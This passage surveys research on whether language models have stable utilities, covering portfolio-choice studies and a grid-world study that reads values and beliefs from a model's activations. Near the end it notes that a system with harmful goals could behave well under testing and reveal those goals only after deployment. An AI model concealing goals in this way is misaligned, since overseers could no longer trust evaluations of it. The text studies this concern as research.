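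Buchanan and Foster found more stable preferences in choices between investment portfolios. They describe a portfolio by its expected return μ and its standard deviation σ, and give it a utility of μ − r × (σ² + μ²), where a higher r means more risk aversion. One portfolio in their example prompt returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. An agent with r below about 1.7 should take the riskier one. All twelve language models were risk-averse, to different degrees. They ranked portfolios consistently and almost always preferred a higher return with lower risk.

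But their preferences also depended on irrelevant details. Moving a portfolio to another position in the list could change its apparent value, and adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two could change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Softmax rules out this change in odds within one prompt, where the logits are fixed, but adding a portfolio creates a new prompt, which can produce different logits. So although softmax describes exactly how a language model picks its next token, softmax with fixed utilities for portfolios only approximates how the model chooses between them.

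Both studies found that choices were orderly within one format but shifted between formats. In the portfolio study, the order of preference usually stayed the same, so the shifts affected choices mainly when two options were almost equally good. In the medical study, the shifts were large enough to make predictions fail. This difference may be partly because the portfolio prompts stated all the relevant numbers, while the usual medical prompt left the language model to estimate the probability itself.

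### Values inside a language model

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined a network's choices with its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They recorded 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world with a key and a locked door. Their value model assigns each situation a weighted sum of its associated activations, then predicts moves using a softmax over the values of the situations those moves lead to. This model is a one-step form of maximum-entropy IRL, with α fixed at 1. They sampled the language model's answers at a temperature of 0.7.

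In situations it had not seen in training, the value model predicted 29.2% of the moves the language model made without reasoning and 45.2% of those it made after reasoning. Random guessing among the four possible moves would get 25%. In a separate test on maps with four rooms, the researchers trained the value model twice on the same activations, once to predict the language model's own moves and once to predict the best moves. Its accuracy was 45.4% on the language model's moves and 96.0% on the best moves. The activations contained enough information to identify the best move almost every time, but the language model often chose a different one.

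Okcu and colleagues also trained a separate program to estimate the language model's beliefs about its situation from its activations. They define an action's belief–action gap as how much lower its expected value is than the best action's, given those beliefs. Suppose the language model appears to believe there is an 80% chance it is in one place, where going up is worth 2 and going left 1, and a 20% chance it is in another, where going up is worth 0 and going left 3. Going up is worth 1.6 on average and going left 1.4, so going left has a gap of 0.2.

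The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 afterwards, although the estimated beliefs became less certain. This suggests that reasoning brought actions closer to the inferred values without making the language model more certain of where it was. However, the researchers fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be in the same units. A gap can also mean that the inferred values are wrong, which is a serious possibility when they predict fewer than half of the moves. Okcu and colleagues accept that their method doesn't recover the language model's true values and can't identify the cause of each mistake.

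They also tested what influences the choice. They interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence saying that the second most likely move was correct. The language model always switched to that move when the probability of the move it would otherwise have made was below 70%, and switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. Adjusting the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random adjustment did. Researchers can therefore read information relevant to a choice from a network without having found what controls the choice.

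### Utilities or a summary of choices

Some researchers take results like these as evidence that language models have utilities, while others think that utilities merely summarise a model's choices in one setting. One argument for the first view is that a few fitted numbers can predict much of a model's behaviour. A ranking fitted to some pairs of outcomes predicts choices within other pairs with about 94% accuracy, which would not happen if the choices were arbitrary. Fitted medical costs also gave some indication of how much a new instruction would help. In the portfolio study, Buchanan and Foster trained an open-weight language model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched that level.

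The evidence against modelling language models as expected-utility maximisers comes from changing the setting. Outcomes they ranked highly didn't make them write better, their questionnaire answers suggested more concern for others than they showed in games, and stating a probability changed the costs implied by their medical decisions. These results may not rule out the approach, since people are inconsistent too and utilities may depend on context. But each utility added for a new context leaves the fitted model less able to predict behaviour in the next one.

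The evidence so far supports local utilities better than general ones. Treating a language model as an expected-utility maximiser often predicts its choices well within one format, but predictions across formats range from useful to misleading. The near-zero altruism in all three games is some evidence for a more general utility, since nobody had told the language models to be selfish. However, a tendency to maximise their own score in anything that looks like a game would produce the same result.

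On Dennett's view, a language model can have utilities to a greater or lesser extent, depending only on how well they predict its behaviour. Someone worried about hidden goals wants more than predictive success because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with harmful goals could behave well in a test to serve those goals. Its choices in the test would then fit harmless utilities, and its harmful goals might show only after it was in use.

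A stronger behavioural test would fit utilities to an AI system's choices in one game, without assigning it a persona, then use them to predict its choices in another game where the same utilities imply different actions. It would also compare those predictions with those of a flexible program trained on the same choices but without utilities. If the utility model repeatedly predicted better, it would be hard to dismiss the utilities as just a summary of the first game.
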